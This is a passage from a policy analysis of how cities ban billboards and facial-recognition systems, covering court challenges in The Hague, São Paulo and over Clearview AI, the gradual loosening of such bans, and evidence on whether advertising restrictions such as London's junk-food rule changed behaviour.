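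The judge in The Hague also rejected the travel companies' complaint that the ban left out other products that harm the climate. This seems right in practice, since a city that had to ban every harmful product at once could never begin. He added that the only opposing interest was commercial, so advertisers could hardly be surprised that the city had put residents' health first.

The companies argued that the ban made it harder for foreign firms to enter the Dutch market. Under the Court of Justice's *Keck* judgment of 1993, a rule about how goods are sold usually isn't a barrier to imports if it affects domestic and foreign sellers equally. The judge found that The Hague's ban affected them equally. He might have looked harder at a 2001 case in which the Court of Justice held that Sweden's ban on advertising alcohol in magazines could hurt foreign brands more, because local people already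 know the domestic ones. But the Court allowed Sweden to justify the ban on health grounds, and the judge in The Hague found that the city's aims would justify its ban even if it did restrict trade.

The companies also relied on an EU directive on unfair commercial practices, which stops countries from giving consumers more protection than it provides. The judge held that this limit applies only to rules that protect consumers' economic interests, whereas The Hague's ban was meant to protect health and the climate. The companies would have had a much better argument if the council had also justified the ban as a way to protect residents from misleading offers.

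Flights and cruises are services, but the judge considered only the EU's rules on goods, so whether the ban complies with the rules on services remains untested. The Dutch minister told parliament that a national ban would also have to satisfy the rules on services, and gave this as one reason for not proposing a ban soon. The Polish case concerns those rules, so the Court of Justice's answer could also affect Dutch cities.

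### The ViaQuatro doors

São Paulo's courts have also ruled on an advertising system that analysed faces. In April 2018 ViaQuatro, the private company that runs the metro's Line 4, installed platform doors with advertising screens and cameras in three stations. Software detected faces in front of each door, estimated people's age and sex, and classified their expression as happy, dissatisfied, surprised or neutral. Advertisers could learn from this how passengers reacted. Passengers had to go through the doors to catch a train.

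The city had no ban on such systems. Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, sued that August under general consumer and privacy law. ViaQuatro answered that the software only detected faces, without identifying anyone or storing images. In September a judge ordered the company to switch the cameras off or pay R$50,000 a day, and it complied.

In May 2021 the court held that ViaQuatro had captured passengers' images for commercial purposes without properly informing them or getting their consent. It prohibited the company from doing so again without consent and awarded R$100,000 in collective damages, which in Brazil go to a public fund. Both sides appealed, and in May 2023 the state's Court of Justice raised the damages to R$500,000. No later ruling seems to have changed that result.

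The cameras had run for about five months, so the final award came to a little over R$3,000 a day. That is small for a line carrying roughly 700,000 passengers a day, and far less than Idec had asked for. The threat of R$50,000 a day did more to stop the practice. The case is still useful to cities because the court didn't accept that software is harmless just because it doesn't identify anyone, a defence Cadillac Fairview had also used in Canada.

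### Clearview AI's free-speech defence

Clearview AI has tried hardest to defend facial recognition as free speech. By 2020 the company had copied some three billion online photographs, computed a template for each face, and sold police forces a service that found matches for a picture they uploaded. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the company that year under Illinois's biometric privacy law.

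Clearview's lawyers compared the company to a search engine. They argued that it collected photographs that were already public, analysed them and told its customers what it found. A government can't normally punish someone for gathering public information and expressing an opinion about it. Clearview also relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing without the doctors' consent. The Court said that creating and disseminating information is speech.

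In August 2021 an Illinois state judge accepted part of this argument. She agreed that Clearview's work had some connection with speech, but found that the law regulated how the company measured people's faces and did not stop it from publishing photographs or saying who was in them. She therefore applied the intermediate test from *United States v. O'Brien*, the 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. Under that test a government may regulate conduct that has an expressive side if it has an important reason unrelated to the message and restricts speech no more than necessary. She decided that the Illinois law met the test, and a federal judge reached much the same conclusion in February 2022.

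Both cases ended in settlements, so neither decision was final. In 2022 Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database. In 2025 a federal judge approved a second settlement that gave the people in the photographs a claim to 23 per cent of the company. No higher American court has ruled on Clearview's free-speech defence.

The defence did better in Canada. In May 2025 a judge in Alberta found that the province's privacy law limited free expression too much, because it would have required consent even for an ordinary search engine to index people's web pages. He widened the exception for published material but accepted the privacy commissioner's finding that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for its own collection of photographs. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by regulating face templates rather than the collection of photographs.

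### Speech, conduct or data processing

A shop that scans its customers has a weaker speech argument than Clearview. The shop uses unpublished images from its own cameras and shares what it learns only with its guards. Hardly anyone would call a metal detector speech, though it also gives a guard information about a visitor.

Opponents of a ban can argue that an alert is a statement, in effect "this person stole here last month", and that if creating information is speech, as the Court said in *Sorrell*, then so is computing a face template. That reasoning would make nearly every privacy law a restriction on speech, including the rules on credit records and medical files, and courts have been reluctant to go that far. They do protect filming in public, however, particularly filming of the police, so a ban on recording would face a much stronger objection than a ban on analysing faces afterwards.

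The classification matters because it decides who has to justify what.

| How a court sees face analysis | Who has the burden | What they must show | Likely fate of a general ban on templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, under a rule that singles out a message or speaker | The city | A compelling interest and a narrow rule, or something close to it | Probably falls |
| Conduct with some speech in it | The city | An important interest unrelated to the message, and no needless limits on speech | Probably survives |
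| Conduct only | The company | That the rule has no rational basis | Survives |
| Data processing, under EU law | The company | A legal ground for using each person's data | The company may be breaking the law even without a ban |

Under EU data protection law, a company may not process biometric data to identify people unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. A supermarket that scans shoppers against a watchlist must therefore justify the practice even if the city has passed no rule against it. In the United States, the city has to produce evidence for its rule if a court treats the scan as even partly speech.

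Vermont lost *Sorrell* largely because its law restricted marketers but left researchers free to use the same records. An American city's ban on facial analysis for advertising alone would have a similar weakness, although opinion polls suggest it would be the easiest kind to pass. A rule that forbids everyone to derive face templates, whatever the purpose, is safer in court but harder to get through a council. A city can also safely restrict its own departments, because a police force has no free-speech right against its own council.

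### Whether a European city may go further than the AI Act

European cities are more vulnerable to the claim that they lack the power to impose a ban. The judge in The Hague's case was able to rule that the directive on commercial practices didn't apply because the city had a different aim. A city that banned facial analysis couldn't make that argument under the EU's AI Act, because the Act itself aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Its first recital says that member states may not restrict the use of AI systems unless the Act allows them to.

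The Act lets countries pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification, and EU data protection law lets them add limits on processing biometric data. A ban on shop watchlists could rely on both, but both give the power to member states, so national law would have to pass it on to cities. A ban on screens that estimate age probably couldn't rely on either, because estimating someone's age doesn't identify them. A city would be safer restricting those screens through the contract for its own bus shelters, as Dutch cities did with fossil advertising before the ruling in The Hague.

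## Preventing later exceptions and repeal

A ban that survives in court can still be weakened gradually. São Paulo's council has never repealed the Clean City Law, but over twenty years Congress, two mayors and the city's landscape commission, the CPPU, have each allowed or tried to allow more advertising. Most of them used openings the council left in the 2006 text.

### Election signs and bus shelters

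The Clean City Law allows election signs to the extent that federal law does. In September 2009 Congress changed federal law to let candidates hang signs of up to 4 m² on private property without a municipal licence and place movable easels and placards along the streets. In the 2010 campaign, a shop with a narrow front could display only 1.5 m² of signage with its own name, while a candidate could hang a 4 m² sign on the same wall. The city had no power to stop this. Congress later closed most of the gap with a 2013 law that banned the easels and a 2015 law that cut the limit for signs on private property to 0.5 m².

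Kassab had removed advertising from the streets, but he made the next exception himself while he was still mayor. In 2011 the council passed the separate law on street furniture that it had put off in 2006. In 2012 a consortium called Ótima won a 25-year concession for bus shelters with advertising, and JCDecaux won one for clocks. Kassab could fairly say that the council had planned for this from the start and that the city got its shelters without paying for them. But the contracts run until 2037, and a later council that wanted the advertising gone would probably have to buy the companies out.

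Under the next mayor, Fernando Haddad, fines fell by 90 per cent, which weakened the ban without any change to its text.

### What bill 239 would change

In 2023 councillor Rubinho Nunes proposed rewriting the law's central provisions. São Paulo Secreto, a city guide, reports that most councillors backed his bill in a first, symbolic vote in May 2025. In a symbolic vote, the chair declares the result without recording individual votes. The table compares the 2006 law with the bill as filed (Nunes, 2023, *Projeto de Lei 01-00239/2023*).

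| Subject | Law of 2006 | Bill as filed |
|---|---|---|
| Shop signs per property | One, or two on the longest frontages | No limit |
| Frontage under 10 m | 1.5 m² | 4 m² per sign |
| Frontage of 10 to 100 m | 4 m² | 12 m² per sign |
| Frontage of 100 m or more | Two signs of 10 m² | No limit stated |
| Parks, streets, bridges, lamp posts, blank side walls | Signs banned, with few exceptions | Bans deleted |
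| Heritage sites | Signs may not spoil the view | Signs may not spoil the view of "at least 30%" |
| Advertising signs on any plot | Banned | Ban deleted |

Press summaries say that the bill would bring billboards back and let them hide up to 70 per cent of landmarks such as the Theatro Municipal, the city's opera house. The filed text is less clear. It deletes the article that bans advertising signs on every plot, but keeps one that allows only signs identifying the business on a built plot and another that allows almost no signs on an empty plot. It also keeps a rule that no sign may even partly block the view of a listed building, which should protect the Theatro Municipal. The clause protecting the other 30 per cent could mean 30 per cent of each heritage site or 30 per cent of the city's heritage sites, and the second reading would leave most sites without that clause's protection. A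 judge might still decide that the council plainly meant to allow billboards and interpret the remaining articles accordingly.

The Rio Times' *The Fight Over São Paulo’s “Times Square” Has Just Begun* describes a bill that would create "lighting districts" on Avenida Paulista and around Santa Ifigênia, an electronics shopping area. The filed version mentions no such districts, so the text has probably changed since filing. In March 2026 the bill was still waiting for its second vote.

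### Boulevard São João

Mayor Ricardo Nunes's administration had meanwhile found a way to allow large screens without changing the law. The owners of the company that runs Bar Brahma, at the crossing of Avenida São João and Avenida Ipiranga, proposed LED panels of 300 to 1,000 m² on four buildings there and projections on a fifth. The largest panel would have the area of 37 of the old standard billboards. People soon called the plan São Paulo's Times Square.

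In return, the company offered to restore the façade of the church of Nossa Senhora do Rosário dos Homens Pretos, a statue and a historic clock, and to add street furniture. The city first valued these works at R$6 million and later at R$7.9 million. The whole project would cost the company far more, R$42 million according to Correio da Manhã (2026) on 24 April and R$44 million according to Correio da Manhã's *Kassab critica ‘Times Square paulistana’ e condiciona apoio à lei* (2026) four days later. Presumably the screens account for most of the cost beyond these works.

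The city's heritage council approved the plan in February 2026. A public consultation then opened and was due to run until 24 March, but the city published the CPPU's decision to approve on 13 March. The commission had argued for about four hours before a close vote, according to Mengue's *Justiça nega recurso de Nunes e mantém suspensão da Times Square de SP* (2026). It attached 18 conditions, according to Correio da Manhã's *Comissão aprova Boulevard São João* (2026). For instance, the panels could run only from 5 a.m. to 11 p.m., their brightness was capped, and sponsors could have no more than 30 per cent of the screen time.

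City hall had said that the screens would carry cultural and public content and no commercial advertising. Giving sponsors 30 per cent of the screen time is hard to reconcile with that statement. Across four panels, each lit for 18 hours a day, it comes to more than 21 hours of sponsors' messages daily.

Andrea Matarazzo and others sued. Under Kassab, Matarazzo had run the department that oversaw the district offices and was in charge of enforcing the law. On 27 May a judge suspended the project. The city appealed, and on 12 June the appeal judge, Fausto Seabra, refused to lift the suspension. He saw "reasonable doubt" about whether the part of the law that allows agreements with companies covered the deal, and thought that deciding before the consultation closed might have damaged the legitimacy of the process. He also saw no irreparable harm in waiting, whereas the panels could change the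 historic centre considerably. Mayor Nunes said one person had suspended the project with a stroke of the pen.

On 21 September the full chamber of the court kept the project on hold, according to *Justiça de SP mantém suspenso projeto da “Times Square paulistana”* (Macia, 2026). The city had argued that its technical bodies had examined the plan and that no third party had objected. The second claim is odd, given the four-hour meeting and the public complaint by Abooh, the outdoor advertising companies' association, that the city never consulted it. Seabra answered that a court can still check whether an act is legal after technical bodies have approved it. He also raised possible hidden costs to the city, such as inspecting the panels and the effect on its existing advertising contracts.

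The court has not yet decided whether the project is legal, and new evidence could change the suspension. Sacchitiello (2026) reported in *Times Square de SP* on 30 September that the promoters were still talking to brands while they waited.

### How the clause on new technologies made it possible

The city bases its case largely on article 47 of the Clean City Law, which lets the CPPU set terms for new technologies and "distinctive projects" that the law does not provide for. The city treats the boulevard as such a project, which the plaintiffs dispute.

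The plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument on the text. The clause covers what the law doesn't address, but the law does address signs on the blank side walls of buildings, and bans them whatever they are made of. Electronic screens were also known in 2006, since the same law, as published by Prefeitura de São Paulo, lists electronic text panels among the kinds of street furniture. A commission's power to set terms for something the council left open doesn't let it license something the council forbade. Still, "distinctive projects" is a loose phrase, and the city can argue that nobody in 2006 had imagined a whole street corner run as an open-air venue.

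Another article lets the city sign cooperation agreements with companies that maintain public places. It was apparently written for small plaques, because it requires the city to set the plaque's size in proportion to the value of the company's works. Messages that announce such cooperation don't count as signs under the law. Kassab's administration issued detailed rules for these agreements in 2008 and replaced them with Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Decreto nº 52.062, de 30 de dezembro de 2010* (2010). Together, the two articles allow, in principle, a screen of 1,000 m² that thanks a firm for mowing a square.

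The length of the deal is also a problem. The law as passed in 2006 limited cooperation agreements to three years, but The Rio Times reports that this one lasts 15. A company that spends R$42 million on a project can hardly earn it back in three years from 30 per cent of the screen time, which may be why Mayor Nunes has also argued for longer hours.

The commission does refuse some screens, including an LED panel on the façade of the Allianz Parque football stadium in 2026 (Prefeitura de São Paulo, 2026). But a body that decides case by case will sooner or later approve a screen for a sympathetic reason, such as restoring a church, and the next applicant will cite that approval.

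Kassab said in April 2026 that he might oppose the boulevard if it interfered with the law. By then the state's governor, Tarcísio de Freitas, had posted AI-generated pictures of a version much larger than the approved plan, with advertising all over the façades. The pictures are a fair guide to what some of the boulevard's supporters would like next.

### Santa Monica sells its exception

Santa Monica, California, banned off-site advertising in 1985. In January 2026, its council created a district on and around the main shopping street for up to 16 digital billboards of up to 1,000 square feet (93 m²) each. The city had declared itself in fiscal distress, and many of the street's shops had been empty since the pandemic. In August, Hall (2026) reported in *Digital Billboards Coming to Santa Monica Promenade* that crews were mounting the first frames.

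Operators will pay $500,000 per display at the start, then 20 per cent of gross revenue or $500,000 each year, whichever is more, with the payments rising by 3 per cent a year from mid-2027. The city expects $3.5 million to $7 million a year if operators build all 16 displays, but the minimum payments for 16 would total $8 million. The city's range would match the minimum payments from 7 to 14 displays.

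The agreements last 30 years. A city can recover from a budget crisis in five, but Santa Monica would then have the screens for another 25 unless it paid to remove them. To get the income, the council also waived landmarks commission review for six historic buildings.

Santa Monica got better terms than São Paulo, though. At roughly six reais to the dollar, the works offered for the boulevard are worth about $1.3 million. That is about $110,000 per panel per year over three years, or about $22,000 over fifteen. Sponsors in São Paulo would get only 30 per cent of the display time, compared with 80 per cent for advertisers in Santa Monica, but this explains only part of the gap.

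Earlier exceptions can complicate later ones. In 2022 Santa Monica had already given BIG Outdoor a 20-year franchise for about 30 digital kiosks, which contain cameras and carry advertising. City staff admit that the billboards could take revenue from the kiosks. Seabra had the same worry about São Paulo's contracts. An operator that has paid for one of the few legal sites in a city has good reason to oppose more of them, though it would do so to protect its revenue rather than to keep the streets clear of advertising.

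### The same routes in AI

Both cities loosened their bans by routes that are open in AI policy as well.

| Route | Advertising | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A body that can grant exceptions | The CPPU in São Paulo | San Francisco's police, for the first year of a new technology |
| Income or a free service for the city | Santa Monica's billboards, São Paulo's bus shelters | Free camera alerts for the police in New Orleans |
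| A technology the rule did not foresee | LED panels | Live alerts from privately run cameras |
| Successors with no stake in the rule | Ricardo Nunes in São Paulo | The New Orleans council elected in 2021 |

The New Orleans city council banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. The ban's sponsor, Jason Williams, then left to become district attorney, and five of the seven councillors who took office in January 2022 were new. That July, with murders rising and the mayor asking for the technology back, the council voted 4 to 2 to allow it for investigating violent crimes. The police had to send a still image to a state centre, where two examiners had to agree on any match. They also had to report their searches and could not use the software for general surveillance. Politico studied the records of the first year and found that most searches failed to identify anyone and that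 nearly all concerned Black people.

The live system didn't appear in those reports. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that Project NOLA, a private non-profit, had been running facial recognition on more than 200 cameras around the city. For about two years, it had sent alerts to police officers' phones when somebody on its watchlist walked past. The council had written its rules for searches that officers request, but the system sent these alerts automatically. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April.

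Her pause didn't settle the matter. A few days before the Post published, ten men escaped from the city's jail, and Project NOLA's cameras helped the state police find one of them in the French Quarter. This result of an unauthorised trial was the best argument for allowing live alerts, and within weeks the council was considering an ordinance to do so.

Virginia's legislature changed its mind faster and more carefully. In 2021 it barred local police from using facial recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it, and in 2022 it passed one. Police may now use the software for listed purposes if the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has found it at least 98 per cent accurate across demographic groups. They may not use it to track people live in public places, and a match alone can't justify an arrest. The ban lasted a year, but it gave legislators time to write conditions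 they might otherwise never have written.

San Francisco's Proposition E kept the city's ban on facial recognition, but lets the police use other new surveillance technology for up to a year before they need a policy for it. By then officers will be used to the technology, the city may have to break a contract to stop using it, and the department can point to arrests. The CPPU's early decision on the boulevard had a similar effect, since residents would have been commenting on something already agreed.

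France gave its exception an expiry date. A May 2023 law let software look for suspicious events in camera footage, but only until 31 March 2025. The committee that evaluated the trial found the software fairly good at noticing people in forbidden areas and poor at spotting things like abandoned luggage. Parliament nevertheless voted to extend the trial to 2027. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had little to do with the transport bill legislators had attached it to. The government, which had first justified the trial by the 2024 Games, then put an extension to the end of 2027 into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

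The European Union has loosened its AI Act mainly by postponing deadlines. The amendments of July 2026 delayed most of the duties for high-risk systems, which include remote biometric identification, by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The official reason is reasonable: the technical standards that companies need to comply weren't ready. But the Act mostly spares systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. Hawaii likewise spared the billboards standing in July 1965. Every month of delay therefore adds to the number of cameras that will escape the rules for years, though systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030.

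### Making a ban harder to loosen

A common proposal is to require more than a simple majority to weaken a ban. The votes in this history suggest that requiring two-thirds of all council members would have made a difference.

| Vote | Result | Two thirds needed | Would it have passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo, ban on billboards, 2006 | 45 of 55 members | 37 | Yes |
| San Francisco, ban on facial recognition, 2019 | 8 of 11 members | 8 | Yes, just |
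| New Orleans, repeal, 2022 | 4 of 7 members | 5 | No |
| San Francisco, Proposition E, 2024 | About 54% of voters | 67% | No |

Four votes are a small, hand-picked sample. The rule also has a legal weakness. An ordinary council usually can't bind the next one with its own by-law, so the threshold has to be in a city charter or a higher law. American ballot measures are sometimes protected from repeal. Alaska's constitution stops the legislature from repealing a measure within two years of its taking effect, and this applied to the 1998 billboard measure. In California, a city council generally can't change an ordinance that voters adopted by initiative without going back to the voters. But a measure that allows more cameras can be as hard to undo as one that forbids them.

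Recording how each councillor votes is an easier step. In São Paulo, councillors could anonymously back a bill to repeal the billboard ban in a first-round vote. Kassab had made his name with the ban and won an election partly on it, so some of them might have hesitated if their votes had been recorded.

Publishing exceptions helps if it happens early enough. The Clean City Law requires the city to publish cooperation agreements in full within 30 days of signing them, but by then opponents can only sue. A better rule would require the city to publish the draft, wait for the consultation to close and answer the main objections before any commission votes on it. For facial analysis, the published entry should name the software and whoever supplies the alerts. Otherwise, an arrangement like Project NOLA's would remain undisclosed.

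The right to sue has the strongest record of these remedies, since without it the panels at Avenida São João might well be lit by now. Brazil's constitution lets any citizen ask a court to annul an official act that harms the environment or the historic heritage. Suits have drawbacks, and one in this case is that nobody is restoring a church façade. Suits protect a ban only against officials who exceed their powers. If the council passed a version of bill 239 that clearly allowed the panels, the plaintiffs would lose most of their case.

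A city can narrow the opening itself by splitting the power over new technologies in two. A clause might read:

> The commission may apply this law to a technology that the law does not mention. Only the council may permit something that this law forbids, and only by a recorded vote and for no more than three years at a time.

Under this clause, officials could respond quickly to a new device but would have to go back to the council to allow one. Companies will rightly call this lopsided, but it is justified because an owner can install a hundred cameras while a council is arranging its first hearing, and removing them is much harder than keeping them out. Three years should be long enough to test software, though not to recover the cost of a giant screen.

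### When the evidence changes

All these safeguards can also protect bans that should be loosened. When American cities banned facial recognition in 2019 and 2020, many councillors relied on evidence that it made far more mistakes with Black and Asian faces. The software has improved greatly since then. A council that banned it because of its errors should look at the new error rates, but a two-thirds rule could let a minority block a system that now finds missing people with very few false alerts.

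Better accuracy weakens the case for a ban if the council feared that police would stop the wrong people, although the false alerts that remain in London still fall mostly on Black people. But a more accurate system is worse if the council objected to people being identifiable everywhere they go. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance gave both reasons, so supporters and opponents of the ban can each claim that the evidence supports them. Councils seldom say which finding would change their minds, but they could write it into the ban. Virginia legislators set such a condition, 98 per cent accuracy, but only when they ended the ban there.

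Billboards raise this problem much less, because the complaint against them doesn't depend on a measurement that engineers can improve, and a brighter, sharper screen still blocks the same view.

Fixed review dates suit rules that rest on technical evidence, but the important choice is what happens if nobody acts by the date. Baltimore's ban on private facial recognition had an expiry date, so its opponents only had to wait. In France the exception was due to end, so the government had to ask parliament for more time and argue for it in public after an unflattering evaluation. Its first attempt failed. A city that is unsure about a camera system could let the permission expire by default and leave the ban without an end date.

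## Judging whether a ban worked

A review date is of little use if nobody measured anything before the ban began. People have argued over São Paulo's ban for nearly twenty years with few measurements, and they often confuse three questions: whether the advertising disappeared, whether its harm decreased, and whether it moved elsewhere. The city plainly cleared its billboards, but we can't tell from that how much residents gained. A commuter who now passes the same advertisements in a metro station may have gained little.

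### How many billboards came down

Most accounts, including Tomasek's *Schöne Fassaden* (2013) and 99% Invisible, say that 15,000 billboards were removed. The city's own account, published by NYC Global Partners, says that 15,000 stood before the law and 1,500 were removed. The lower figure is almost certainly a misprint. Whoever wrote the city's text probably worked from Adbusters' *São Paulo* (2007), a magazine article published four years earlier, and dropped a zero. The sentence with the lower figure closely matches one in the article. Both say that legal challenges "have left a handful of billboards standing", but the article then describes a city "stripped of its 15,000 billboards". The article also called it unclear whether the clean-up could work in other cities, and the city's text says in nearly the same words that it can.

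The figure of 15,000 billboards removed is also unreliable. It matches the city's estimate of how many stood before the law, and other estimates ranged from 5,500 to more than 20,000. Apparently nobody counted the billboards as they came down, and writers assumed that nearly all of them had gone. That assumption is probably right, since nobody disputes that the billboards vanished. Some accounts add 300,000 shop signs, but according to 99% Invisible, that is how many signs owners had to remove or risk a fine, so some may have stayed up.

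A count from 2007 also doesn't cover later years. Tomasek reports that the city granted 76 of 106 requests for exceptions between January and September 2013. That September, the council approved its first exceptions for hospitals and churches.

### What residents thought

The best-known approval figure, more than 70 per cent, has an equally doubtful origin. Adbusters attributed it to unnamed surveys, and the city later attributed it to a single 2007 survey without naming the pollster. GOOD's *A happy flourishing city with no advertising* reported that 70 per cent of residents called the law "beneficial" in 2011, but didn't say who had asked them.

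Two polls by Datafolha, the polling institute of the group that owns Folha de S.Paulo, are better evidence. *Diretrizes para controle de anúncios comerciais na paisagem urbana* (Casarin, 2018) reports that 63 per cent supported the ban in August 2007. Tomasek reports that 68 per cent supported it in May 2013. Support therefore seems to have stayed at about two thirds.

It is harder to say whether the law changed anyone's mind. Shortly before the council voted in 2006, the pollster Ibope found that residents did not rank visual pollution among the city's worst problems, though most considered it serious, according to Casarin and Santiago. The survey was published by a billboard trade body, which had no reason to exaggerate the complaint. But Ibope didn't ask the question that Datafolha asked later, so the two polls can't be compared directly.

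Casarin also interviewed 60 people, mostly shop owners and managers, on three shopping streets between 2010 and 2012, before advertising returned to the city's bus shelters and clocks. Most said São Paulo had become more pleasant, and they mentioned restored façades and clearer views of squares and parks. Most didn't miss the advertising, though some missed the light from a row of panels beside an expressway. Fewer than half had more trouble finding shops. When Casarin walked the streets with participants, she found that the position of signs caused more trouble than their size, because people can hardly read a sign fixed flat to a wall until they are almost in front of it.

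These shopkeepers had paid for the change, which makes their approval more persuasive. Some complained about the cost of redoing their façades, and a few interviewees regretted the jobs lost at billboard companies. But Casarin acknowledges that her sample wasn't random and that she doesn't know what these people thought before 2007. On Rua Oscar Freire, workers had also rebuilt the street and buried its electric cables, so some people there may have been reacting to the removal of the wires.

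### What the billboards had hidden

According to 99% Invisible, removing the signs exposed favelas that few people had known about and immigrants living inside the factories where they worked. The Clean City Law contained nothing to help these residents, though it may have made them harder to ignore. Removing the signs also exposed crumbling façades, and Tomasek writes that owners then renovated many of them. The city credits the law with encouraging this, which is plausible, but there seems to be no count of renovations before and after the law.

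Judging the law by the area of wall cleared would count the destruction of art that residents valued as progress. In 2008, city workers painted over a 680-metre mural by Os Gêmeos, twin brothers whose work was then on show at Tate Modern, according to Emerging Europe. After a public outcry, the city created a register to protect street art, and since 2012 it has allowed murals in places the council designates.

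### Where the advertising went

Some advertisers found other ways to advertise outdoors. General Electric hired muralists to paint its logo on three tower blocks, and shops painted their buildings in distinctive colours so customers could still recognise them. According to Tomasek, Brazilian television in October 2013 showed people dressed as action heroes and fairy-tale characters with boards for construction companies round their necks.

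Most of São Paulo's advertising money moved indoors and online, Emerging Europe reports. Eletromidia has about 66,000 panels in malls and metro stations, but that number isn't comparable with the usual figure for the city's old billboards, which is less than a quarter as large. The company works in many Brazilian cities, and its panels are far smaller than a 27-square-metre billboard, though each can show many advertisements in an hour. Indoor screens can also be used to monitor their audience, as ViaQuatro's platform doors were.

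Emerging Europe cites a forecast that spending on social media advertising in Brazil will rise from $3.1 billion in 2025 to $4.6 billion in 2029, or about 10 per cent a year. São Paulo's Clean City Law can't have caused much of that growth. It took effect in January 2007, the month Apple announced the first iPhone, and advertisers have since moved to phones even in cities that kept all their billboards. To estimate the law's effect, a researcher would have to compare São Paulo's advertising spending in each medium with that of a similar city without a ban, starting some years before 2007, and no one appears to have done this.

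### London's junk food rule

The best evidence that restricting outdoor advertising changes behaviour comes from a ban on advertising one category of product. On 25 February 2019 Transport for London, which runs the city's public transport, stopped accepting adverts for food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar on its trains, stations and bus stops. About 40 per cent of spending on outdoor advertising in London went to its sites.

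Yau, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in household food and drink purchases following restrictions on the advertisement*, studied the purchases of 977 households in London and 993 in the north of England, which had no such rule. The households scanned the barcodes of the food and drink they brought home, giving the researchers data for 36 weeks before the rule and 44 weeks after it. The researchers projected London's earlier trend forward, adjusted it for changes in the north, and compared the result with what Londoners actually bought.

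London households bought 1,001 fewer calories a week (6.7 per cent) from the restricted products than projected. That is about 385 calories per person, the equivalent of 72 grams of milk chocolate. Calories from chocolate and sweets were 19.4 per cent lower, but sugary drinks, sugary cereals and savoury snacks showed no clear change. The researchers suggest that drinks companies could keep their brands on display by advertising low-sugar versions, whereas chocolate makers had nothing they could advertise. The Hague similarly allowed airlines to advertise their brands.

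The result is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Yau and colleagues describe it as slower growth in purchases, not an absolute fall. They left out food bought and eaten away from home, because they had limited nutritional data for it and those records were collected differently. Posters on station platforms might affect these purchases most. They also say the changes do not pass a stricter statistical test that allows for their 36 comparisons, although the range they give for total calories looks narrow enough to pass.

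A simpler calculation from their unadjusted averages gives a much smaller effect. It subtracts the change in the north from the change in London:

(13,991 − 14,200) − (15,697 − 15,777) = −129 calories a week, or about 0.9 per cent.

The rest of the 1,001 calories comes from the statistical model, which adjusts for trends, seasons, festivals and differences between households. Those adjustments may well be right, but they make the estimate depend on how well 36 weeks of purchases predict the next 44. In the study's favour, the effect disappeared when the researchers pretended that the rule had begun in September 2018, and purchases of unrestricted food did not change. The estimated effect on sugar, 81 grams per household a week, is nearly three times the 29.5 grams found for Britain's tax on sugary drinks. Yau and colleagues take this as a sign of the rule's potential, but it could also be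 a reason to suspect that the estimate is too high.

### Bristol finds no effect

Bristol, in the west of England, has also tried something similar. Its 2021 policy against advertising junk food, alcohol, gambling and payday loans on council sites took full effect in April 2022. Buckland, Sillero-Rejon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the changes in household purchases of foods and drinks*, used much the same method as the London researchers and found no evidence that people bought less junk food.

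| | London | Bristol |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising covered | About 40% of the city's outdoor spending | About 30% of the city's outdoor sites |
| Households in the city | 977 | 217 |
| Comparison households | 993 in the north of England | 795 in Cardiff, Sheffield and Gloucestershire |
| Weeks before and after | 36 and 44 | 74 and 59 |
| Change in calories from junk food | −6.7% | +6.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | −10.1% to −3.2% | −0.7% to +12.9% |

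Buckland and colleagues think the policy removed too few advertisements to matter. Before it took effect, only 11 per cent of the posters at Bristol's bus stops would have broken its rules. If that share held for all the council's sites, which account for 30 per cent of the city's outdoor advertising, the policy changed about 3 per cent of the total.

That explains why purchases didn't fall, but not why they were estimated to have risen by 6.1 per cent. Removing posters for crisps can hardly make people buy more of them, so the rise probably reflects chance or something the researchers couldn't measure, as they partly concede. If so, the same method could produce a misleading fall of similar size. London's sample was more than four times as large, which makes a chance result less likely there, but its 6.7 per cent estimate needs confirming elsewhere. In *The health, cost and equity impacts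 of restrictions*, Thomas, Breeze and colleagues (2022) based their model of the rule's health benefits on the London estimate, and Buckland and colleagues quote the resulting saving in health and social care as £218 million. Any error in the 6.7 per cent would also affect that figure.

### Why outright bans lack such a study

No comparable study of an outright ban seems to exist. Hawaii and Vermont acted long before anyone recorded household shopping by barcode. São Paulo applied its law to the whole city at once, and Kassab wanted to improve the city's appearance, which shopping records can't measure. Yau and colleagues could test whether purchases of unrestricted food stayed the same, but a ban on all advertising leaves no unrestricted products to compare.

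Researchers could have studied São Paulo's ban by surveying people there and in another large Brazilian city before and after 2007, or by comparing road accidents near former billboards with accidents elsewhere. It is too late to run the pre-2007 survey, but old accident records may survive.

### Does facial recognition reduce crime?

A city that bans facial recognition also has to ask what it has given up. In a 2024 study, the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and four colleagues compared 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020. They found that violent crime and homicide fell in cities whose police adopted facial recognition, relative to cities that had not yet done so, and that racial gaps in arrests for violence did not widen. In 2022, however, Johnson and three colleagues had found that police forces using the technology arrested Black people at higher rates and white people at lower rates.

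The 2024 study is the strongest evidence that facial recognition reduces crime, but police forces choose when to adopt it, and a force that buys it may hire detectives or open a crime analysis centre in the same year. The researchers can't fully separate these effects. The size of any effect on homicide is also hard to explain when most searches identify nobody, as in New Orleans. The study mostly concerns searches of stored photographs, so it provides little evidence about live cameras.

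The evidence on live facial recognition comes mainly from the police. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from it in the year to September 2025, when its cameras scanned more than three million faces, or over 3,000 for each arrest. Some of those people were wanted for serious offences, and the arrests are a benefit. But the total doesn't show how many of them officers would have caught anyway, or how many arrests the same officers would have made on other duties. It also doesn't show how many arrests led to convictions or whether crime fell.

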